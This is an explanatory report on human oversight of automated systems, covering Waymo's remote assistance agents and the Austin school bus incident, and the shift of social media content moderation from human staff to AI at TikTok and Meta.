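Uber's safety driver sat in the car and could take the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its overseers sit at screens hundreds or thousands of miles away, and they don't follow any particular car. When a car's software has low confidence about something, it sends them a question. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the workers give advice and the software continues to control the car.

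In February 2026 Waymo told a Senate committee that some of these workers were in the Philippines. That month Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Their replies, which begin with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), describe the job in detail. But each company was describing itself, and all left out some of the most useful numbers.

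### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares asking for remote help to phoning a friend. The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane. Waymo says it may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone. The system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and may answer a question about it or suggest a path around the obstacle. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning.

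According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an agent answers a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the software keeps control of the car and continues working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. If an answer does arrive, the software can accept it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the route. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

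This design avoids much of the vigilance problem. Agents do not have to watch an uneventful road, because they get requests only when there is something to look at. They also do not have to prevent collisions, since Waymo leaves braking and swerving entirely to the software.

Remote agents have less context than the plant operators Bainbridge described. Those operators had time to get a feel for the process before they took over, while a remote agent has seconds to understand a street they may never have seen. The software also determines which situations reach an agent. If it makes a mistake with high confidence, it won't send a request for help, so no agent can correct the mistake.

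### Remote driving and continuous watching

Remote driving means directly controlling a vehicle's steering, braking or speed from a distance. Tesla has run a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025 and permits remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

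Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than remote assistance does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 10 mph travels about four and a half feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays are. With remote assistance, a late answer should only leave the car waiting, provided the software can keep the car safe in the meantime.

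Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though one of its tools comes close. The tool lets an agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep out of the traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Both kinds of work differ from the safety driver's job in Tempe, which was to watch continuously. Waymo's agents do not watch cars and wait for trouble. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, "TeleGuidance tacticians" do monitor the fleet, but they give guidance only when a car requests it.

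### Waymo's agents

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendors and also supervises them directly.

Agents in the Philippines need a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. They must speak English at an upper-intermediate level (B2 on the European scale). Waymo requires all applicants to have had a clean driving record for at least five years and to pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Uber accepted weaker driving records from its safety drivers.

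Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request. They practise on recordings of real events and then handle live requests under supervision. They must recertify every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before returning to live work. Team leads review a sample of each agent's cases and hold monthly coaching sessions. As described, this is much closer supervision than Uber's operators had in Tempe.

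Waymo keeps the most complex work for its Event Response Team, whose agents are its most experienced and all work in the United States. They deal with collisions, the police, passengers and tow trucks. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries. The car had braked by itself before an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed it to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

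A few experts keep the hardest cases, but some of the cases sent to agents in the Philippines are not trivial. An agent who suggests a path around an obstacle influences where a car goes on a public road.

### What the ratio of cars to agents can show

With 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty, there are about 43 cars per agent. The ratio is higher for everyday requests because the 70 include the Event Response Team.

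The ratio of 43 cars per agent is an average across the whole fleet, some of which is always parked, charging or under repair. No agent has a fixed group of cars. The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars need help, because the same number of agents could handle very different numbers of requests. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour on average. If 70 agents spent half their time on requests that took 30 seconds each, they could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or roughly one for every six miles driven. If they spent a tenth of their time on requests that took three minutes each, they would handle 140 an hour, or roughly one for every 170 miles.

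The figures are more useful for comparing agents with the drivers they replace. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and training. Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used less than two minutes of agents' time. If a human taxi driver completes two rides an hour, the same rides would take 200,000 hours of driving, 17 times the agents' hours. Waymo also employs mechanics, cleaners and roadside staff, but it clearly saves far more by needing so few agents than it could by paying them low wages.

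Waymo's fleet has grown since February. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) describes these as almost three quarters of the cars the company owns, which implies a fleet of roughly 3,900. Waymo has not published a newer count of its agents. If 70 were still on duty, there would be one for about every 56 cars.

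Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At February's ratio, that would take about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionately fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. Expanding to new places may counteract this. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and its cars kept running into situations they weren't prepared for.

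### Pay

In its statements about its agents, Waymo does not mention their pay in either country. The nearest American comparison is Uber, which now works with other companies' self-driving cars and offers remote support specialists in Phoenix a base rate of $25.90 an hour, plus benefits and possibly a bonus. Uber asks applicants for a year of experience in operations, technical support or similar work and an understanding of American traffic laws. The base rate is a little higher than Uber's safety drivers earned in Tempe in 2018, when a dollar bought more.

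Jobs on the road pay about the same. TaskUs' *Autonomous Vehicle Roadside Assistance Agent* advertises for workers near Novi to go out and rescue stuck self-driving cars for $25 an hour, plus 10% at night. It does not name the client. Another vendor, Transdev, offered at least $23 an hour in Phoenix to people who test Waymo's cars from the driver's seat (*Autonomous Vehicle Drivers*, 2025).

Wages in the Philippines are generally much lower, so Waymo very probably pays less for agents there, but the saving on each ride is small. At Uber's $25.90, the agents' time would cost about 76 cents a ride if all of them worked in the United States. Even if the half in the Philippines worked for nothing, Waymo would save 38 cents a ride in wages. That would be nearly $8 million a year, and the total would grow with the fleet.

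CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) gives other reasons for choosing the Philippines, including its data protection law, internet connections and workforce. It reports that the agents include people with backgrounds in mapping, vehicle tracking and driver-assistance technology. The evidence comes from unnamed sources and people connected with the outsourcing industry's trade association, who have an interest in presenting the work as highly skilled. If the report is right, some of the lower-paid agents may know more about the technology than their American colleagues, though they would still be less likely to have driven on American roads.

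Some of the expertise has moved into designing and supervising the job. In May 2026 Waymo was offering $190,000 to $234,000 a year for a manager to develop the agents' training and hold vendors to it (*Fleet Response (ERT/RAD) Training Program Manager*, 2026). The bottom of that range is about $91 an hour, three and a half times Uber's rate for a remote support specialist. The manager needs at least ten years' experience developing training.

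### Staffing at the other companies

The other six companies that replied to Markey all keep their agents in the United States. The details below come from their letters and their answers to his office's follow-up questions.

| Company | Where agents work | Requirements and background | Hours | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | American or Philippine licence; five years' clean record | Shifts of about 9 hours | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
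| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US licence for three years; ride-hailing or similar experience preferred | 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Driving licence; computer and communication skills | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US licence; five years' driving history | 12-hour shifts | Not disclosed |
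| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence; remote operations experience; relevant degree preferred | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100 to 140 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days' training | Not disclosed | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | US centres | US licence; clean record | Not disclosed | 200 ms |

These operations differ. Aurora runs driverless trucks, while Motional's cars typically still have a person on board to supervise, so a mistake by one of Motional's remote agents is more likely to be caught.

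Aurora comes closest to keeping the original workers. It has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists, though it did not say how many. They are employees who qualify for bonuses and company shares, and they already know how a truck behaves on a highway. New recruits need only an ordinary licence, so later specialists may lack that knowledge, as would follow from Bainbridge's argument.

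May Mobility strongly prefers agents with a degree in a field related to self-driving vehicles, so it also runs against the pattern of leaving checks to less-skilled workers. Its agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. Aurora gives them breaks away from their desks and lets them report fatigue without penalty, but judging an unfamiliar scene is harder in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift.

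The work may also become harder as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6% because the cars can now handle many of these obstacles themselves. Motional did not publish the total number of requests, so it is unclear whether the remaining ones are difficult or just different. But if the software keeps taking over easy requests, a company that hired agents to answer simple questions will eventually need more capable people.

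### Markey's findings and Waymo's arguments

Markey's office criticized all seven companies most for refusing to disclose how often agents help the cars. It argued that cars which need frequent help are less autonomous than the companies claim. Waymo had already told Markey that the raw number of requests would be misleading, because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers, and that the figures were trade secrets. Waymo could meet the first objection by publishing both the total number of requests and the number that agents answered.

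That number matters for judging oversight as well as autonomy. Suppose Waymo's agents answered one request for every 20 miles driven. They would give 200,000 answers a week, and if one in a thousand were wrong, the cars would receive 200 wrong answers. At one request for every 2,000 miles, the same error rate would produce two wrong answers a week.

The office also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven to use agents overseas, and the only one with a substantial share of agents without a US driving licence. Motional had a few without one because of physical disabilities. Waymo had stressed in its letter that its overseas agents never drive the cars, have local licences and are trained on American road rules. A US licence proves that someone has passed a test on those rules, but the rules differ between states, and no ordinary driving test examines whether a person can interpret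 a video feed from someone else's car. Testing the agents on recorded American road scenes would provide better evidence than either country's licence. Waymo says it uses such recordings in training, but it has not published the results.

Waymo's overseas agents have slower connections than its US agents, but the difference has little practical effect. Waymo argued in its letter that the route a signal takes through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its delays are about as long as the blink of an eye. Markey's office replied that, by Waymo's own figures, the typical delay is two-thirds longer for agents abroad, at 250 milliseconds instead of 150. The extra tenth of a second each way adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already takes several seconds, mostly because a person has to look and decide. If an answer takes five seconds, another car approaching at 30 mph will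 have travelled 220 feet. Out-of-date advice is therefore a danger, but moving every agent to the United States would hardly reduce it.

Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, which spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites examining the agents' training and daily work. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice and that the agents' tasks counted as remote assistance, not remote driving. The best practice comes from an industry consortium, and Aurora says it led the effort to write the definitions. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has procedures and follows them, but its agents could still often give wrong answers, and Waymo has not published their error rate.

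The company's safety record is more reassuring. By its own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. This suggests that wrong answers seldom led to serious injuries. But the crash figures reflect the software and the agents together, so the agents could still have given poor advice that the software usually rejected or that happened to do no harm.

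All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. His office doubted this because of an incident in Austin a few weeks earlier.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to stop. The road has two lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video to describe what happened next.

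An empty, oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

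The car was acting correctly until the remote agent advised it. In signal detection terms, the agent's answer resembles a false alarm because it overturned a correct output. People usually add human checks to catch a machine's errors, but any check can also introduce one.

The agent was in Michigan, so this case does not show that overseas staffing caused the error. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. A slow connection probably did not cause the error, because the car was standing still and the stop arms were out before the question and after the answer. The case also does not show that agents in the Philippines are as accurate as those in the US. Waymo would have to publish both groups' error rates on the same kinds of question to allow that comparison.

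The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked for a single yes or no on two points, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the agent did not recognise the bus, did not see the signals or misread the question. The agent was responsible only for answering this narrow question, and the software determined what the car did with the answer. An agent asked whether the car should stay where it was might have looked for children, or wondered why it had stopped.

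Narrow questions are quick to answer and require little knowledge of driving or of the car's plans, which makes it easier to train agents and to send the work to a vendor. Agents can also answer them without knowing what happened in the previous minute. But an agent who sees only a small part of the problem is less likely to notice that the answer makes no sense.

Pressure to answer quickly is another possible cause. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. A computer can time every answer, but a person has to review a case to tell whether the answer was right, and Waymo's team leads review only a sample. Agents could reasonably conclude that a slow answer is more likely to be noticed than a wrong one. But an agent loses certification immediately for a known mistake, which is a strong reason to be careful. The NTSB has not reported how long this agent took, what the screen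 showed or whether requests were queued, so there is no direct evidence that the agent rushed.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo's software is designed to refuse an unsafe path. If an agent suggests driving through a space that a cyclist is about to enter, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. In Austin, the agent answered a question instead of suggesting a path. There may have been nothing physically in the car's way, and it was wrong to proceed because of what the lights and stop arms meant. The software had sent the agent a question about that meaning because it could not determine it with confidence.

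Bainbridge doubted that people could check decisions that a computer makes better than they do. Driverless taxis reverse the problem, because the software has to check a remote assistant's answer to a question it could not settle itself. It can protect the car from bad advice only when it has an independent way to detect it.

The car did have one clue, because its software had identified a possible school bus. Suppose Waymo's cars send this question to agents 1,000 times, and in 900 of those cases there is a school bus with active signals. Even agents who are right 99% of the time will wrongly answer "No" in nine of the 900 cases, and they will correctly answer "No" in 99 of the other 100. Nine of the 108 "No" answers are therefore wrong, so a car that always acts on "No" will pass a stopped bus one in every 12 times it moves off.

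Waymo could reduce the danger by sending every "No" to another agent. In this example, that would add 108 checks to the original 1,000. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, the number of wrongly passed buses would fall from nine to about 0.1. The real improvement would be smaller, because both agents might be looking at the same unclear picture. Waymo could also ask about the bus and its signals separately. Because wrongly passing a bus could kill a child, while a needless wait only delays the car and annoys the drivers behind, Waymo could also have the car wait longer when the agent's answer contradicts the software's tentative assessment.

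### Other school bus violations

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. By late November 2025 the Austin school district had documented 19 cases and asked the company not to operate when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official then emailed to ask whether Waymo would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

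In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced at least some of these violations to its software, which is designed to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including school buses. After an update in August 2025, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a bus as an obstruction that should move. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this fault. Its explanation does not involve remote agents, but remote assistance is badly placed to catch this kind of error, because nothing obvious would prompt the software to request help once it has determined that the car should move.

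Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The January incident came eight weeks after the fix. This time the car stopped and its software sent a question to a remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened its inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. The regulator also wants to find out what caused them, and its findings could show whether agents' answers played a part in more than one case. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre. That is encouraging, although citations include only the violations that the authorities detect and act on.

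The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. By early December 2026 it had not published a probable cause for the 12 January incident, and its account from March was still preliminary.

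## From staff moderators to automated filters and contract reviewers

People help Waymo's software when its confidence about a street scene is low. Social media companies similarly use people to judge posts that automated filters cannot settle, but on a far larger scale. TikTok's policy director, Alistair Law, told British MPs that users upload about 100 million videos to the platform every day (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

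Some content moderators work directly for the platform, and others work for vendors, usually for lower pay. Since 2024, TikTok has cut hundreds of jobs in trust and safety, the department that handles moderation, and moved work to AI and vendors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead plans to have AI take over much of the work of lower-paid vendor staff, while its own experts make the hardest decisions.

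### How a post reaches a moderator

Most platforms follow a similar sequence. Software scans each post during upload. It can compare an image with a database of known child abuse material, which requires no judgement about meaning. For anything new, a classifier (a program trained on past decisions) estimates how likely the post is to break each rule. The software removes posts that score above an upper threshold set by the company, publishes those below a lower one, and queues the rest for moderators.

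Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 0.5% of 100 million videos break the rules, and a filter flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 475,000 videos and wrongly flag 995,000. If the platform removed everything the filter flagged, about two-thirds of the removals would be mistakes.

Sending every flag to a person would be expensive. *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) describes a moderator who reviewed 800 to 1,000 videos a day. At 900 a day, reviewing 1.47 million flags in one day would take more than 1,600 moderators. If the company raises the threshold for automatic removal to protect harmless videos, it has to either send more videos to moderators or let more bad ones through.

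Posts can also reach moderators later. Law told the committee that TikTok runs the automated checks again when a video reaches certain view counts, and refers some videos to a person. Users can report posts that the filters passed, and authors can appeal against removals. Companies also audit their moderators by having a second reviewer decide a sample of the same cases. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of those cases on which the two agree, so a moderator who applies a rule correctly gets a lower score if the second reviewer misreads it.

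A harmful video will never reach a moderator if the classifier rates it as safe, few people watch it and nobody reports it. The share of removals left to people has also shrunk quickly. In October 2024 TikTok said automated technology removed 80% of violating content, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). In the second quarter of 2026 automation accounted for over 97% of 188 million removed videos, Elton reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

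TikTok (2026) told the MPs in a letter that it removed 153 million videos in the last quarter of 2024. If the 80% figure held for that quarter, people removed about 31 million. In the second quarter of 2026, people removed fewer than 6 million, or roughly 60,000 a day. Moderators also review many videos that they leave up, so their workload may not have fallen as steeply.

### What is left for people

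Filters do best on posts that resemble ones moderators have already judged. The remaining cases depend more on context. The same footage of an attack can be propaganda on one account and news on another. A slur can be used as an insult or quoted in a complaint about racism. Satire often copies the thing it mocks. A moderator may need to recognise a local politician, follow a dialect or know the code word a group adopted last week to evade the filters.

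When software takes over the easy posts, moderators' work gets harder even if their skill has not changed. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts and correctly decides 99% of the 800 easy ones and 75% of the 200 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 94.2%. If software handles the easy posts, the same moderator's accuracy falls to 75%. If an easy post takes ten seconds and a hard one takes 100, the average time per decision also rises from 28 seconds to 100. A manager who kept the old targets would conclude that the moderator had become slow and careless.

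The same effect can distort comparisons between people and AI. A filter that handles mostly easy posts should have a lower error rate than the moderators who get the rest, even if it would do worse than them on the hard ones. A fair comparison requires testing both on the same posts.

Moderators also see material that most people would try to avoid. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that the job involved pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explained that moderators have to watch a disturbing video to the end and work out exactly where it breaks a rule.

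RMIT reports that doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators at one contractor with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, but it does not say how many they examined, so the rate is unknown. At another contractor, some moderators became addicted to graphic content or moved towards extreme views after reading misinformation and hate speech every day. Meta lets its reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but a recent Australian study questioned whether this works.

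The harm to moderators can also weaken oversight. The Berlin moderator told Zimmermann and Davies about sleep problems and said most people leave after three or four years. With each departure, the company loses someone who has seen hundreds of thousands of cases.

Automation can reduce the amount of graphic material moderators see. Law told MPs that the amount reaching TikTok's moderators had fallen by 76%. How much less each moderator sees depends on how many people share the rest. If TikTok had halved its moderators over the same period, each would see 52% less. That would still be a large improvement, and it is a good reason to automate some of this work whether or not the software is more accurate.

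### Facebook's vendors

By the end of the 2010s, Facebook relied heavily on vendors to review posts at sites in the United States, the Philippines, Kenya and elsewhere. In 2019 The Verge reported on moderators in Phoenix who worked for the vendor Cognizant. They earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. A moderator might spend less than 30 seconds on each item and review up to 400 a day. Facebook's accuracy target was 95%, so a moderator who reviewed 400 items a day could make 20 mistakes and still meet it.

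In Nairobi, some Facebook moderators who worked for the vendor Sama took home as little as $1.50 an hour, according to a 2022 report in Time. Their pay was a poor measure of their skill, since they judged posts in African languages and Facebook would probably have struggled to find that knowledge among its better-paid staff in California.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which American moderators said the work had damaged their mental health. RMIT notes that Facebook also agreed to provide counselling. The settlement did not cover moderators in Kenya or the Philippines.

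### TikTok's cuts in London

TikTok also used vendors, but it kept hundreds of trust and safety staff on its own payroll in London. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that in 2022 TikTok's own moderators in Britain earned about £2,000 a month, while some in Colombia who worked for the vendor Teleperformance earned £235. The Colombian workers also described demanding or impossible targets, deductions from their pay and extensive surveillance.

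In October 2024 TikTok told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British trust and safety staff that they might lose their jobs. In its email to them, the company promised to use more technology and work more closely with outside firms. In August 2025 it began a second round that put more than 400 London jobs at risk.

TikTok said most of the affected staff were not front-line moderators, LBC reported. Law later told MPs that the worldwide cuts included people who labelled content for AI and people who trained teams to interpret the rules. Losing trainers could still affect quality, because moderators who have learned the rules differently will make inconsistent decisions. Agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London staff, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal.

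The company argued that it was making moderation better as well as more efficient. Law said TikTok tested each change for speed and efficacy before making it. He said automation avoids the trade-off people often face between speed and accuracy, and lets the remaining specialists concentrate on nuance and new trends. TikTok had expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024 and reported spending the same amount in 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that it simply wanted to spend less on safety, though it doesn't show how much of the money was spent on people.

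MPs wanted to see the tests, and in November 2025 they complained that TikTok had shared neither its data nor its risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The company replied that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter. By March 2026 it had completed the cuts and shared some of the data with Ofcom, the British regulator, so Ofcom may be able to judge the claim even though the public can't.

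At the March hearing, the committee's chair raised a new police report that offenders had used TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing certain acts on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, another MP, said a human would have spotted this instantly. A person watching one of those streams might well have spotted it, but someone would first have had to choose that stream from a huge number. The case shows a serious failure of moderation, but it doesn't show that the job cuts caused it.

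The dismissed workers attribute the timing of the cuts to union busting. TikTok started the redundancy process a week before a planned vote on union bargaining, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026), and three former employees brought a legal claim. Moderators told The Independent that they had wanted a union because of strict targets and a system that pitted them against each other. TikTok called the claims baseless. If the workers are right, the timing is poor evidence that the AI was ready to replace them.

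### The Berlin strikes

TikTok planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs and 15 jobs in the department that deals with livestream creators, out of about 400 staff in Berlin. It planned to give the work to AI or outside providers, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). The cuts included the people who moderated German-language videos.

The trade union ver.di called a one-day strike on 23 July 2025, which it described as the first by employees of a social media platform in Germany. In a statement published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), the union said TikTok staff had spent months training the AI that would replace them, and that conditions at the outside providers were significantly worse. It argued that moderators need deep knowledge of culture and politics to recognise hate speech and false news. It warned that without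 them TikTok could become a platform for manipulation campaigns, as the union said had happened during Romania's presidential election.

Desmarais reports in *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* that TikTok said it wanted to bring the work together in fewer locations "to streamline workflows and improve efficiency". The company could probably save some money this way even without better AI, since a larger site can cover nights, holidays and sudden surges with fewer spare staff.

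The workers' examples of AI errors were mostly general. Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok’s AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance* reports that they complained of false alarms on harmless content and of missed violations. A moderator called Hannah gave a more specific example in ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany’s TikTok Go on Strike*. She said that she immediately recognises a video that glorifies eating disorders, with thin bodies and weight-loss tips, but that AI cannot because it doesn't understand context.

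Hannah's example is plausible for older filters but weak as a claim about all AI. A current model that analyses pictures and speech together could well connect thin bodies with weight-loss tips. It might have more trouble distinguishing that video from one in which a person recovering from an eating disorder shows old photographs as a warning. Neither Hannah's example nor the general complaints include an error rate, which the moderators could not have calculated without TikTok's own data.

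The union Ver.di asked for three years' salary in severance and an extra 12 months' notice. Staff held five one-day strikes and began a four-day strike on 23 September, according to the European Federation of Journalists. An arbitration committee instead set minimum severance at €17,000, rising with length of service, plus €3,000 for each child and €5,000 for a disability. Some workers whose right to live in Germany depended on their contracts got a longer notice period. The union ended the dispute without a collective agreement, and about 150 people lost their jobs, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*.

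TikTok replaced the Berlin team with AI and contractors at the same time, so if German-language moderation got worse afterwards, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the software was less capable, the contractors knew less, or the contractors knew as much but had too little time to use that knowledge.

### The 2026 cuts

In July 2026 TikTok cut more trust and safety jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The largest known plan was for Ireland, where the company proposed to cut 667 jobs, or 40% of its staff in the country. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that most of these jobs were in trust and safety teams that serve Europe, the Middle East and Latin America.

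The Irish plan appears to cut specialists as well as routine reviewers. In an open letter quoted by Israel, the workers' union said those at risk included people who write the rules, experts on local languages and markets, and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. Law had told MPs that the company was freeing staff like these to do more difficult work.

The letter listed jobs at risk before TikTok had decided on the final cuts. By August the company planned to create 320 new posts, for a net loss of about 300 workers, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Whether TikTok loses expertise will depend on who fills those posts. In September it announced further lay-offs in Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

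### Meta's plan to automate the vendors' work

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would reduce its reliance on vendors to enforce its rules. Those vendors include the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). More advanced AI would take on repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. Experts would design, train and evaluate the systems. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account or report someone to the police.

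This would reverse the usual pattern of leaving checks to cheaper workers. In Autor and Thompson's terms, Meta would automate the less expert tasks and leave the harder ones to fewer people, which should raise the pay for that work. But in its announcement, Meta does not say how many jobs will disappear, how many experts will remain or what it will pay them. At one contractor in Dublin that does moderation and AI training, 720 jobs are at risk, according to RMIT.

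Meta may also struggle to develop future experts. A moderator who has made thousands of routine decisions has learned what ordinary violations look like and how users try to disguise them. As Bainbridge feared for automated plants, the next generation may never gain that skill unless Meta gives new experts practice on cases the AI would otherwise handle.

Meta cites early test results to support the plan. Its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, and views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

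These are substantial gains if they hold up in wider use, but they don't all reflect the same ability. A system might catch twice as many violations because it classifies each post more accurately or because it checks more posts than people have time to review. The 5,000 extra scam attempts suggest that coverage matters a great deal. Software can also combine clues from a whole account. In one of Meta's examples, it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which might look harmless to a person who saw it on its own.

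Meta says its new automated systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. A mediocre filter could improve moderation in a language that had no moderators but worsen it in one that had a skilled local team. Meta's announcement does not break down accuracy by language, so we can't tell from it which languages gain.

By June 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were handling about half of the review requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These requests were the cases left after older filters had dealt with most violations.

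The expected savings run to billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the motive. It says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more real violations. These percentages are hard to interpret without the original rates. If people got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, for example, the models would get 87 wrong, a much smaller gain than the 60% reduction Meta reported for sexual solicitation.

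Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has raised the concern that systematic errors could affect millions of decisions, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). Such errors can do harm even when the average error rate falls.

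If one moderator in ten misreads a harmless new slang phrase as a threat, the moderators will remove about a tenth of the posts that use it, and an author who appeals will probably reach someone who understands it. If a model misreads the phrase, it may remove every post that uses the phrase, and an appeal to the same model will fail. The model could still be more accurate than the moderators overall, but its mistakes would repeatedly affect the people who use that phrase.

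Human review of appeals is the obvious safeguard. Meta promises it for disabled accounts but not for removals of single posts. The company says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that the Oversight Board will for the first time examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts. That could provide some outside evidence on the decisions that affect users most.

### Looking for a before and after

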